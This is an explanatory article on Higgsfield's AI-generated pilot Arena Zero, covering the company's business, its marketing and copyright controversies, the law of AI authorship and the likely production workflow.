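# Arena Zero and the Higgsfield Original Series: the AI-generated pilot of April 2026 and what followed

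## Higgsfield and AI video before the pilot

*Arena Zero* is a ten-minute science-fiction film that Higgsfield, a San Francisco company selling AI video tools, made with generative AI and released in April 2026. Higgsfield presented it as a pilot, a first episode that tests whether a series is worth producing, and launched its new streaming page, Higgsfield Original Series, with it. The film drew notice partly for its length, since AI models produce video only seconds at a time, and partly because Higgsfield announced alongside it that audiences would vote on which shows should continue and that influencers could license their faces to AI productions.

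### How a generative video model makes a clip

A generative video model is an AI system that produces video from text, still images or other video. Most current ones use diffusion, a method that gradually turns random noise into a picture. To train such a model, engineers take a very large number of captioned clips, compress each one into a grid of numbers and mix in random noise. A neural network receives the noisy grid and the caption and predicts which part is noise. The training process then adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the error. After enough clips, the network can remove noise from a grid so that the result fits the caption.

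To make a new clip, the software runs the same process starting from a grid of pure noise. The network removes a little of the noise, guided by the user's text, and repeats this step, often a few dozen times, until the grid is clean. A second network expands that grid into frames. The process produces all the frames together, so a coat that is red in the first second usually stays red in the fifth. If the user supplies a still image, the software can fix it as the opening frame, which leaves mainly the movement to fill in. Each run is called a generation, whether or not anyone uses the result.

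Clips are short mainly because longer ones take much more computation. The network divides the grid into small patches, each covering a bit of the picture for a fraction of a second, and in the standard design it compares every patch with every other. A clip of *n* patches therefore needs about *n*² comparisons, so thirty seconds of video, with three times the patches of ten seconds, takes nine times the comparisons. Engineers have shortcuts that reduce this work, but long clips still take a lot of computation. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, told Asplund in November 2025 that, as a rule of thumb, video takes roughly 100 times as many tokens (the units in which a model processes data) as text (*Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*). Quality also drops with length. Software can extend a clip by using its last frames as the start of the next stretch,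 but small errors then accumulate, and faces and rooms slowly deform.

A longer film therefore has to consist of many separate generations, and a character's appearance tends to drift between them. If the text asks for a woman of about thirty with short dark hair and a scar on her chin, millions of possible faces fit. Each generation starts from different noise and produces a different one, and by default nothing carries over from one run to the next. The usual remedy is to supply the same reference pictures of the character every time. This narrows the range a good deal, but a few pictures cannot show how a face looks from every angle and in every light.

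Character consistency, which means keeping a face, body and clothing the same from shot to shot, was a recent achievement when Higgsfield made its pilot. *How Higgsfield turns simple ideas into cinematic social videos* (2026), an OpenAI customer story from January of that year, describes earlier models in which characters drifted, products changed shape and longer sequences broke down. It adds that many of Higgsfield's workflows would not have been viable six months earlier. OpenAI was promoting its newer models, but the weakness it describes in the older ones follows from how the method works. Clips have since grown longer. *Higgsfield*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, says the newest version of Higgsfield's film-making tool takes up to 50 references and produces clips of up to 30 seconds. Even at that length, ten minutes of film needs at least twenty generations, and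 in practice many more, because most shots in a drama last only a few seconds and many generations are discarded.

### From a selfie app to a tool for marketers

Sacra dates Higgsfield's founding to 2023. Mashrabov started it with Yerzat Dulat, the chief technology officer. When Higgsfield announced a funding round in September 2025, it also named Mahi de Silva, its chief strategy officer, as a co-founder. Mashrabov had come from Snap, where he led generative AI. OpenAI credits him with inventing Snap's lenses, but Higgsfield (2026) makes a narrower claim in a funding announcement, describing him as a co-founder of AI Factory, which Snap bought in 2019 and whose technology was behind Snapchat's Cameos and face filters.

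The company is headquartered in California but has strong ties to Kazakhstan. Sacra's *Higgsfield at $230M ARR* (2026) calls it "Kazakhstan-founded", and the company keeps an office in Almaty, the country's largest city. Mashrabov told Asplund that the region supplied unusually good engineers, and that eleven people on the team, including himself, had won international competitions.

Higgsfield's first product was Diffuse, a phone app launched in April 2024 that made personal AI videos from selfies. Mashrabov told Asplund that the app reached a million users in two months, but too few of them stayed. The people who used it most were visual-effects artists and professional marketers, who wanted finer control than a phone screen allowed. Higgsfield moved to the desktop and launched its present web product on 31 March 2025. Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI video startup Higgsfield eyes a $5bn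 valuation* that the company did not exist before March 2025, which is true only of the web product.

The appeal to marketers was price. Mashrabov told Asplund that a minute of commercial video could cost $500 to make with AI, compared with $100,000 by conventional means. Both are round figures from someone selling the product. He conceded that established advertising agencies mostly used Higgsfield for storyboards, the sketched plans of a film's shots, and still resisted putting AI footage into finished work.

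According to Sacra, Higgsfield raised $8 million in a seed round it announced in April 2024, $50 million in September 2025 and $80 million in January 2026. Higgsfield told Reuters that the January round valued the company at over $1.3 billion (*AI video startup Higgsfield hits $1.3 billion valuation with latest funding*, 2026).

All the revenue figures are annual run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. A company that takes in $25 million in one month has a run rate of $300 million, regardless of what it earned in the previous eleven months. Dina (2026), in *Higgsfield Series B*, warns that the measure makes a company growing this fast look stronger than it is. The figures below combine the company's statements with Sacra's estimates, and the last one comes from Forbes' *Racist Videos And Payment Problems* (2026), an article mainly about complaints against the company.

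| Date | Annual run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $11 million | Sacra |
| August 2025 | about $20 million | Higgsfield, in Dina |
| November 2025 | $100 million | Sacra |
| Mid-January 2026 | $200 million | Higgsfield, in Reuters |
| January 2026 | $230 million | Sacra, estimate |
| Early February 2026 | over $300 million | Forbes |

The sources disagree about how quickly Higgsfield doubled its run rate to $200 million. Forbes wrote that the company claimed to have done it in two weeks, whereas SiliconANGLE (2026) gave two months. Sacra's figure for November fits the slower pace. The run-rate figure closest to the release of *Arena Zero* dates from early February. The next, $500 million, comes from Constantin at the start of July.

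### A business built on other companies' models

Higgsfield is a model aggregator, a service that sells access to several companies' AI models through one interface. Customers pay for a subscription that includes credits. Each generation uses some of these credits, and better or more expensive models use more. Forbes reported that the web app used twelve video models in February 2026. According to Sacra, Higgsfield's main outside models later that year were Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance and the Chinese model Kling for video; models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance for still images; and others for voice and sound.

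Higgsfield trains some models of its own, the best known of which is Soul, now in a second version called Soul 2. NVIDIA's customer story about Higgsfield calls Soul 2 a video model in one place and a text-to-image model in another. It is probably a text-to-image model, since Reuters' *Higgsfield’s valuation soars fourfold to US$5.4 billion in six months* (2026) also describes it as a tool for images. Images matter a great deal in AI video because a still of a character can serve as the reference for every later clip. But the video itself comes largely from other companies' models.

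Mashrabov rejects the word "aggregator". He told Asplund that it suits fal.ai, a Higgsfield partner that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and that Higgsfield handles the whole process of turning an idea into a video that sells something. His claim has substance, because Higgsfield's staff train open models further and its software writes detailed prompts and picks a model for the task.

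OpenAI's description of Higgsfield's Click-to-Ad feature shows what the added layer does. A user pastes in a link to a product page. A language model identifies the product and what matters about it, and the system matches it to a Higgsfield template that sets the story, pacing and camera movement. A video model then renders the clip. Each generation takes two to five minutes, and users tend to get something usable in one or two attempts, down from five or six. Higgsfield contributes the planning and the templates, but in the version OpenAI describes, both models were OpenAI's.

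Opinions differ on how safe this position is. *Our Investment in Higgsfield AI*, by Intel Capital, which owns a stake in the company, argues that dozens of models now have different strengths and that the best one for a task may not be the best six months later, so a company that combines them doesn't have to predict which will be best. Sacra sets out the risks. Suppliers can raise their prices or restrict access, and some are also rivals, since Google and ByteDance both sell their video models through their own creative tools. If the models become more alike, Higgsfield's camera controls may also matter less. The company also rents much of its computing power from Nebius and other cloud firms that run NVIDIA's chips. Knowing how much of Higgsfield's revenue goes to these suppliers would settle most of the argument, but neither its funding announcement nor Sacra's profile gives that figure.

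### The loss of Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video model, tested that dependence within weeks. OpenAI first showed Sora in early 2024 and released Sora 2 and an app for making short videos in September 2025. By February 2026, Higgsfield was Sora 2's largest customer by both spending and usage, according to Forbes. OpenAI had published its admiring account of Higgsfield's use of the model only in January.

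On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora completely. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was consuming a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app and website closed on 26 April, the month in which *Arena Zero* came out. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set a later closing date, 24 September, for the API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

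The damage to Higgsfield is hard to measure. Higgsfield was Sora's largest customer, but it offered eleven other video models, so how much it depended on Sora is unclear. Its run rate rose throughout the notice period, from over $300 million in February to $700 million in August, so a serious loss of customers looks unlikely. Sacra reports that Cinema Studio 4.0, Higgsfield's main film-making tool, runs on ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, and Sora no longer appears among the video models it lists. Higgsfield could replace one supplier quickly, which is the advantage Intel Capital had in mind, but it still needed another company's model to do so.

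### The company in December 2026

Constantin reported on 1 July that Higgsfield was seeking $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of $5 billion. On 17 August Higgsfield announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, in a round led by the investment firm DST Global. On 23 October it extended the round with money from the investment firm TCV and from NVIDIA, whose chips it already used (Higgsfield, 2026). TrustList's *Higgsfield adds TCV and NVIDIA to its Series B for AI video* notes that Higgsfield did not disclose the amount of the extension.

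A much larger sum may follow. On 7 December, *AI video startup Higgsfield nears a $15bn valuation, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Higgsfield was about to close a further extension at a valuation of around $15 billion. The extension would bring the round to more than $1.5 billion, but the deal had not yet closed.

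Revenue has grown fast enough to account for most of the earlier increases in valuation. Sacra puts the run rate at $1 billion in September and estimates $1.35 billion at the end of October. It also reports the company's statement that it had stopped losing cash over the two months or so before September. Investors paid about 6.5 times the run rate in January and 7.7 times in August. At $15 billion, they would be paying about eleven times Sacra's October figure, so the latest increase would reflect higher expectations as well as higher sales.

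In September Higgsfield reported more than 32 million users and nearly a million paying subscribers, or about 3% of users, according to Sacra. Businesses supplied less than a quarter of revenue in January and most of it by August, Dina reports. The company has said that most use comes from social media marketers doing commercial work, and it has not published separate revenue figures for films or series.

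## Complaints about marketing and copyright, February and March 2026

Two months before *Arena Zero* came out, Higgsfield faced repeated complaints about its advertising and billing, which damaged its reputation shortly before it asked creators and audiences to trust it. In the same weeks, American film studios accused ByteDance, one of Higgsfield's suppliers, of copyright infringement. That dispute raised legal problems for anyone who wants to make a series with models like ByteDance's.

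### Stock footage, racist clips and bills

In late January 2026 Higgsfield's marketing team wrote to Tim Soret, a London video game director, on X. The company was about to launch Vibe Motion, a tool that turns text into motion graphics such as animated titles and logos. It offered Soret $200 to share its post about the launch, together with a clip from a ready-made folder of marketing material. Soret had spent years making motion graphics, by hand and with AI, and noticed that the clips lacked the small visual oddities AI tends to leave. He did not post them, but other people did. Forbes examined the clips and reported on 12 February that some appeared to be templates from Envato, a library of stock material, with Higgsfield's logos pasted on.

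Mahi de Silva, the chief strategy officer, told Forbes that an employee had put the kit together for "ideation purposes" and that it had reached creators by accident because the company's processes had gone "haywire". That may explain how the wrong clips got into the folder, but the payments were deliberate. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, Higgsfield offered creators between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a post, and thousands of similar promotional videos appeared in a short time. Stock footage is also a more serious matter in an advertisement for an AI video tool than elsewhere, because customers take the clips as evidence of what the tool can do.

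The racist videos in Forbes' headline came from the same marketing operation. TBPN Digest's *Higgsfield accused of fake AI demos, racist deepfakes, and copyright violations* (2026), a short third-party summary of the Forbes article, describes shared Google Drive folders with racist clips of Shrek and Mickey Mouse, and deepfakes of the actors Sydney Sweeney and Zendaya and of President Trump, made without their consent. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakh Startup Higgsfield AI* (2026), also a secondhand account, is similar. It adds Elon Musk to the list and says that in some of the clips, the voices of well-known cartoon characters speak racist and sexually explicit lines.

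De Silva told Forbes, "We fully admit that we push the envelope," and added that Higgsfield had learned from X that "it's more controversial content that gets attention". These remarks suggest that the clips were not purely one employee's lapse, but they do not show that anyone senior approved them. TBPN Digest also said that Disney was expected to take legal action over its characters, but cited nothing from Disney.

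Customers complained about Higgsfield's Black Friday sale, which cut prices by up to 65%, to $25 a month, and promised unlimited access to advanced models. Many buyers found that generation became very slow unless they bought extra credits, according to The Times of Central Asia. Higgsfield blamed bot attacks and said it had blocked tens of thousands of fake accounts and refunded about $1.35 million to genuine users.

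A wave of account bans followed in late December. Banned users lost the service they had paid for and could no longer download their earlier work. On 25 and 26 December, the bans reportedly affected customers with Russian IP addresses. The Times of Central Asia dates the bans to December 2024, but Higgsfield's web product did not exist until March 2025, so the correct year is almost certainly 2025. The company eventually attributed the bans to suspicious payments and its anti-bot measures, and restored some accounts.

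Other customers said that the site took payment instantly but made cancelling difficult. No Film School's *Higgsfield AI Gets Its X Account Suspended* also reported that some people paid more for generations through Higgsfield than they would have paid by subscribing to each model separately. This complaint concerns a model aggregator's main service, which is access to many models in one place. None of these accounts shows how many customers had such trouble, and a service with 300,000 paying users will produce plenty of angry posts even if most people are content. The refunds do confirm that the problem in the autumn was real and not small.

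The complaints persisted into August, when Higgsfield (2026) published a page on its website about why people call the company "shady". The page lists unexpected annual charges, trouble with cancelling, sudden bans and aggressive marketing.

### The deleted post and the suspended account

X suspended Higgsfield's main account, which had almost 200,000 followers, around 9 February. Shortly before, the company had angered visual-effects artists with a post, later deleted, claiming that its AI had already replaced dozens of them. Such artists had been among the first serious users of Higgsfield's tools.

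Nobody outside X knows why it suspended the account. The notice read only "X suspends accounts which violate the X Rules", No Film School reported, and Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, said the company had received no explanation. PiunikaWeb wrote that X had probably seen the flood of paid posts as platform manipulation. TBPN Digest pointed instead to Higgsfield Earn, which pays users according to the attention their generated clips attract, and to the amount of rule-breaking material it brought in. Either could be right, but both are guesses. The deleted post is a less likely cause, because bragging about replacing people breaks no obvious rule.

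In a long reply to the criticism on a personal X account, Mashrabov conceded that "internal processes and external communications" had not kept pace with the company's values and promised more discipline, but did not mention the stock clips, the deepfakes or the racist videos. In response to the complaint that creators had earned pennies or nothing for their promotional work, Mashrabov said Higgsfield Earn had paid more than $800,000 to more than 10,000 creators in three weeks. That is an average of about $80 each, but a few people could have earned well while many earned almost nothing, and PiunikaWeb found creators of both kinds.

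Mashrabov hoped to have the account back "shortly". It is unclear whether X ever restored it. On a trust page last updated on 29 April, Higgsfield (2026) praises Mashrabov's public statement but does not mention the suspension. It puts the total paid through Higgsfield Earn at over $1 million. This total and the earlier one are both rounded minimums, but if they are roughly right, the scheme paid out far more slowly in the spring than in its first three weeks.

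Higgsfield kept paying for promotion. When it added ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, several well-known film-making YouTubers posted enthusiastic videos about it. Other creators then published what looked like partnership offers from PR firms working for Higgsfield. The Verge's *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money* reported that fans turned against the YouTubers. In the summer, The Information described a Higgsfield advertisement that closely resembled one released five days earlier by Pika, a rival AI video company. In both, a startup founder finishes an app, gets branding ideas from the AI model Claude and is too shy to appear on camera. The room then dissolves and the founder is suddenly well dressed.

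### When an AI-generated film infringes

Much of what Higgsfield appears to have borrowed in the Pika episode was an idea, and US copyright does not protect ideas, only the particular form an author gives them (their expression). Anyone may write about a boy at a school for wizards, but a film that includes Harry Potter, recognisable by his face, scar, glasses and history, probably infringes. Courts will protect a character independently of any one film if the character is distinctive enough and stays consistent from one appearance to the next, but they do not protect a director's general style.

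To win a copyright claim, the owner of a work has to show that it holds a valid copyright and that the other side copied protected expression from the work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually look at whether the maker had access to the original and how similar the two works are. The maker can infringe without intending to. Someone who independently invents a similar character does not infringe, but an AI film-maker may find this hard to argue, because a model trained on pictures from a film can turn an innocent description into something very close to the film's hero, even if the person who typed it has never seen the film.

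This matters for *Arena Zero* in particular because Higgsfield advertised opponents from "other fictional universes". It also matters that Higgsfield made the film and published it on its own streaming page, because that leaves no customer for a studio to pursue. When a customer generates a clip of Spider-Man, the studio has to decide whether to pursue the customer, Higgsfield or the company that built the model.

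Companies' liability for copyright infringement by their customers is still in dispute. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which an internet service provider is liable for its customers' infringement. Midjourney, an AI image company that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing, has cited that ruling to try to limit the case against it. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If the studios are right, handing out a folder of advertisements starring Mickey Mouse could count against an AI video company in court.

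Real people's faces raise a separate legal question, about consent and publicity rights, which copyright does not settle.

### Hollywood against Seedance 2.0

The studios' main target that winter was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which launched its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February. Within a day, people had used it to make videos of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, Thanos battling Superman on Mars, and a new ending for *Stranger Things*. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that often comes before a lawsuit.

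On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that this was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company. The MPA enclosed examples of clips that reproduced its members' characters and gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done about them.

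The two sides disagreed mainly about who was doing the copying. ByteDance said that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". The MPA rejected that description, arguing that ByteDance itself had infringed, first by training the model on the studios' films without permission and then by releasing it without guardrails, so that it produced copies. The letter called the infringement "a feature, not a bug", as Davies reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*.

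Filters on prompts and finished clips can deal with problems that users cause, but they can't fix a model that was trained unlawfully. The remedy for that might be to pay for a licence or retrain the model. Two members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Democrat Peter Welch and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, asked for something similar on 17 March, when they called on ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 immediately and remove unlicensed work from its data. They dismissed the company's promises of better safeguards as "a delay tactic" and cited a creator who claimed to have reproduced the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents (Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (2026)).

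The dispute has since cooled. On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed an agreement to strengthen the safeguards on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image model (Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026)). Charles Rivkin, who heads the MPA, spoke of months of "constructive engagement", a much milder tone than in February. In their joint announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the two sides described Seedance 2.5 as better safeguarded than its predecessor. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, an article on a Russian games site, offers a little outside support by relaying a test in which the new version refused to generate studio characters and the Cruise and Pitt fight.

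TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted that the parties did not release the agreement's details, so it is hard to judge how much it settles. The announcement concerns safeguards and does not mention payment for past training or a licence for future use. It names ByteDance's own services, including TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the AI tool Dreamina, but not the outside companies that resell its models. Higgsfield, one of those companies, offered Seedance in March and built its main film-making tool on Seedance 2.5 later in the year. Its customers will also encounter the safeguards if ByteDance applies them inside the model or on its own servers, but may not if ByteDance applies them only in its apps.

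ByteDance also still faces at least one separate American lawsuit over training. The suit, which ByteDance failed to avoid in October, alleges that the company scraped YouTube videos to train models, including an earlier one called MagicVideo (MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026)).

### Who owns an AI-generated film

The makers of an AI-generated film can end up owning little of it, even if it infringes no one's rights, because US copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by trying to register a picture that he said a machine had made without any human contribution. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026.

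Few film-makers are in Thaler's position, since they write prompts, choose between results and edit. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the models then available, prompts alone do not make the user the author of the result. A prompt conveys what the user wants, but the model determines how the picture looks, and the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. Generating many versions and picking the best doesn't change this in the Office's view. The Office had already refused to register an image whose maker, Jason Allen, reported revising the prompt at least 624 times.

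People can still hold copyright in what they add to AI-generated work. An artist who draws a character by hand and feeds the drawing to a model keeps the copyright in whatever remains recognisable of it in the result. Copyright can also cover substantial changes that a person makes to a generated image, and the creative selection and arrangement of generated material. The nearest precedent to a series is the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which Kris Kashtanova wrote, using Midjourney for the pictures. In 2023 the US Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

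Under this reasoning, copyright in a ten-minute pilot would cover any screenplay or music written by a person and, in all likelihood, the edit. A single shot taken straight from a video model would probably not be protected. A rival could not copy the whole film, but might be free to reuse a generated shot of a monster. The hero's design would be much more likely to be protected if an artist drew it first than if a model produced it from a paragraph of text.

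For most of Higgsfield's customers this hardly matters, because an advertisement on social media has little value after a few weeks. But the value of a series lies largely in the exclusive right to make further episodes, sequels and merchandise with the same characters, and a studio or streaming service that buys one will want to be sure that nobody else can make them. Producers therefore have a reason to keep drawings, drafts and records of their edits, and to have people do more of the design work than the tools require.

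Higgsfield (2026) told users "You own what you make" in a summary of the terms that took effect on 27 August. Higgsfield said that it makes no claim to users' outputs and lets them use these commercially. This promise is useful, since a platform could demand rights for itself, but it is a contract between Higgsfield and its customers. It cannot create a copyright where the law recognises no author, and it does not bind a stranger who copies the clip.

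### The similarity score

On 13 March, a month after the Forbes article, Higgsfield launched a tool that compares an AI-generated clip with existing works and people and gives it a similarity score. Higgsfield offered it only to customers on its Team Plan, a subscription for groups. The tool shows what the clip resembles, who may hold the rights and where in the video the resemblance occurs, and the customer decides what to do. In the same announcement, Higgsfield (2026) introduced Soul Cast, an image model that restricts uploads of reference pictures, making it harder to copy a real person's face.

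The tool covers more than copyright. It checks for characters from films, television and games, for famous artworks, and for music and other sound. It also checks for public figures, even disguised or altered, which may involve publicity rights, and for logos and advertising slogans, which may involve trademark law. Finally, it looks for what Higgsfield calls "cinematic signatures", such as the visual style of Wes Anderson or Alfred Hitchcock. Anyone is free to use a style alone, so a high score in that category may not indicate a legal problem. Conversely, a short, inconspicuous borrowing can infringe even if the two clips do not look much alike. A producer can use the score to find material that needs review, but a lawyer still has to decide whether there is a legal problem.

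Higgsfield reported that in its own tests on video the tool was 86.6% accurate overall and flagged "incorrect similarities" 13.4% of the time. These are probably measures of two different things, although they add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the second were simply the error rate. A version of the announcement on Higgsfield's website gives 13.3% instead of 13.4%, and reports 48.5% accuracy and 73.8% false positives for an unnamed competitor. The competitor's figures add up to more than 122%, which would be impossible if false positives were simply the wrong answers as a share of all clips.

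A false-positive rate usually means the share of harmless clips that a tool wrongly flags. If Higgsfield used the term that way, the tool correctly clears 86.6% of harmless clips. Its overall accuracy is also 86.6%, so it must catch the same share of problem clips, whatever the mix of clips in the test.

The effect of this on a production depends on how many of its clips infringe to begin with, and Higgsfield has given no figure for that. A hypothetical team might make 1,000 clips, 50 of which infringe.

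| | Infringing clips | Harmless clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the clip | 43 | 127 | 170 |
| Tool does not flag it | 7 | 823 | 830 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only about 43 of the 170 flagged clips, or one in four, would be true matches, because there are so many more harmless clips than infringing ones. If 200 of the 1,000 clips infringed, about 173 of 280 flags would be correct. The tool would still save work in the first case, since a reviewer could check 170 clips instead of 1,000, but it would miss seven infringing clips, and a studio could bring a claim over any one of them.

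## How Arena Zero was made

Aitore Zholdaskali, who directed *Arena Zero*, is a Kazakh film-maker with a background in conventional cinema. According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, he started out shooting weddings and music videos, eventually directed a television series, and needed ten years to get his first feature made. Screen Daily reported that the Rotterdam film festival chose his film *Sicko* for its Bright Future section in early 2026, shortly before the pilot came out.

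When Higgsfield (2026) announced the pilot on 10 April, it said that Zholdaskali's four-person team had run more than 5,000 generations with a tool called Soul Cinema to build the characters and settings. GamesBeat's *Higgsfield launches crowdsourced AI TV pilot where influencers are AI film stars* reports, from the company's reply to a question, that people worked on the story and scenarios before production and that everything after that was AI-generated, including the voices. According to the reply, the production used no voice actors and no motion capture (recording a performer's movements to drive a digital character).

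This account must leave out some human work, because somebody had to choose among thousands of results and cut the best ones into a ten-minute story, and nothing suggests that software did it. The omission doesn't help Higgsfield, since selection and editing are among the few parts of an AI-generated film that US copyright protects. Higgsfield also did not name the rest of the team, but its page about the series credits the episode to the Higgsfield "creative team", so some of them were probably staff.

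### From the script to a starting image

Higgsfield has not published a step-by-step account of the pilot, but its *AI Short Film* gives one for another short film, a comedy about two policemen. In *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, the newsletter writer and AI film-maker pjace interviewed two directors of *Hell Grind*, the action fantasy that Zholdaskali made next. The directors said it built on *Arena Zero*. The workflow below is probably how the pilot team worked. It is inferred from these two accounts and the tools' manuals, except for the human-written story, the use of Soul Cinema and the AI voices, which are on record for *Arena Zero* itself.

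Work begins with a script. On *Hell Grind*, the directors settled the script and a treatment, a prose description of how the film should look and play, before generating any footage. They then divided the script among themselves to work on separate parts.

The team then makes pictures of its characters with Soul Cinema, an image model that produces only stills. The user describes a person or scene and can add a colour palette, and the model returns pictures that resemble frames from a film. The prompts can be very plain. For each of the two leads in the police comedy, Higgsfield typed "A close up of an American policeman". It then used Nano Banana Pro, an image model from Google, to draw a reference sheet from the chosen portrait. The sheet shows the same person seven times on a plain background, in four full-length views and three close-ups, so that later models have more than one angle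 to work from.

The director of *Mork*, a later Higgsfield production about Vikings, found by trial and error that the video model used the tiny faces in these sheets' full-length views and gave the characters exaggerated, cartoonish features. Blurring those faces solved the problem, because the model then relied on the close-ups.

Soul ID is another way to keep a face constant. A user uploads 20 to 80 photographs of one person, and in a few minutes the software learns that person's features and can apply them to any new image. Higgsfield's *How do I create and use a Soul ID character?* says the result will be "clearly the same person", with small drift at unusual angles. Soul ID holds only one person at a time. It cannot invent a face, according to Higgsfield's *How to Turn Your Photo Into a Consistent AI Persona* (2026).

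Higgsfield used Soul ID for the lead in the police comedy, but has not said whether Zholdaskali's team used it. It would be an awkward choice for an invented hero, unless the character's face was based on that of someone on the team. Higgsfield announced Soul Cast, its model for generating fictional actors, on 13 March. *Arena Zero* was online by 26 March, so Soul Cast may have come too late to be much use.

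Sets get the same treatment as characters, because without reference pictures the video model would change the room's design at every cut. The *Hell Grind* team generated one master picture of a museum, used Nano Banana Pro to redraw it from five angles, and joined the results into a collage for the video model to follow. The team made three versions of the building: intact, wrecked by a battle, and dark for the climax.

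With a cast and locations in place, the director can compose a starting still for each shot, which is much cheaper and quicker to redo than a clip. Higgsfield built Cinema Studio around this step. Version 2.0, released on 26 February, offers six simulated camera bodies, eleven lenses and more than fifteen camera movements (Higgsfield, 2026). A grid mode produces up to 16 variations of a shot for the price of one generation, and the director picks one. Version 2.5 lets the user place up to three Soul Cast characters in the picture and adjust its colours before animating it, according to Higgsfield's *Cinema Studio 2.5*.

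Some AI film-makers now skip many of these stills. pjace, who makes a still for nearly every shot, was surprised by how few the Higgsfield directors had made for the later films. The directors often gave the video model the character sheets and the location collage and let it compose the shot. The pilot team may have used either method.

### Movement, voices and the edit

Soul Cinema makes only stills, so another model must have animated them, and Higgsfield has never said which. Its announcement lists the outside models on its platform, including Sora, Veo, Kling and Seedance, but doesn't connect any of them to the film. The likeliest candidates are Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, and the team may have used both. Higgsfield's help page *How do I use Soul Cinema?* suggests Kling or Seedance for animating the tool's pictures. In *Soul Cinema Preview*, the company's early March blog post introducing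 the tool, Matamoros suggests Kling 3.0. *Hell Grind* used Seedance 2.0.

To animate a still, the user describes who moves, what the camera does and what anyone says. In the police comedy, tags such as "@Adil-Cop" specify which character sheet the software should use. The shots with stated lengths last five and seven seconds. Because it is hard to describe in words where five people are standing, the *Hell Grind* team built rough 3D models of its sets in Blender, a free 3D program, with coloured blocks for the characters. The language model Claude turned these layouts and the script into detailed prompts.

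Someone then watches the results and discards most of them. The *Hell Grind* directors told pjace that they kept the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations. Scenes with several characters are much harder to get right. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that making them feels like playing "a slot machine", and that some shots need hundreds of attempts before everyone is in the right place.

Several current video models generate speech and matching lip movements along with the picture, using dialogue written into the prompt. A character's voice could easily change from one generation to the next, so the *Hell Grind* team put the same short description of the voice, such as "Deep Japanese voice", into every prompt. The directors also learned to leave pauses between lines, because a model speeds up the whole performance when the dialogue is too long for the clip.

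The voices in *Arena Zero* may have come from the video model or from a separate speech model. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Higgsfield is here with AI film streaming platform*, a mostly favourable review of the visuals, singled out the main character's audio as a weakness. Higgsfield has not said how the team made the music and sound effects.

The last stage is conventional. On *Hell Grind*, the directors sent their sequences to a lead editor, who assembled them. The team matched the colours from shot to shot in DaVinci Resolve, a standard professional program, and added grain and glow to soften the digital look. Colour matching matters more than usual in an AI-generated film because the lighting can change slightly with each generation.

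### What 5,000 generations amount to

The number of generations gives a rough idea of how much the pilot team discarded. If the average shot lasts four seconds, the ten-minute film has 150 shots, and 5,000 generations come to about 33 per shot. But some of the generations were stills. If half were, the team made 2,500 video clips, or about 17 per shot. These estimates depend heavily on the number of shots and the split between stills and video, and Higgsfield has published neither.

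| Average shot length | Shots in ten minutes | Generations per shot | Video attempts per shot, if half were stills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 200 | 25 | about 13 |
| 4 seconds | 150 | about 33 | about 17 |
| 6 seconds | 100 | 50 | 25 |

If the clips were about five seconds long, 2,500 of them would add up to almost three and a half hours of video for a ten-minute film.

It is also unclear whether the 5,000 generations include video. According to the announcement, the team made them with Soul Cinema, which cannot make video. Taken literally, this means that all 5,000 were stills and the video attempts were additional. Higgsfield may have used the name loosely, but nothing else it has published settles the question.

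It is also unclear what Higgsfield counts as one generation. Soul Cinema returns up to four pictures at a time, so 2,500 still generations could have yielded 10,000 pictures. A longer video clip can contain several shots. If each successful clip supplied three of the film's 150 shots, the team would have needed only 50 successful clips, and 2,500 attempts would mean 50 for each one.

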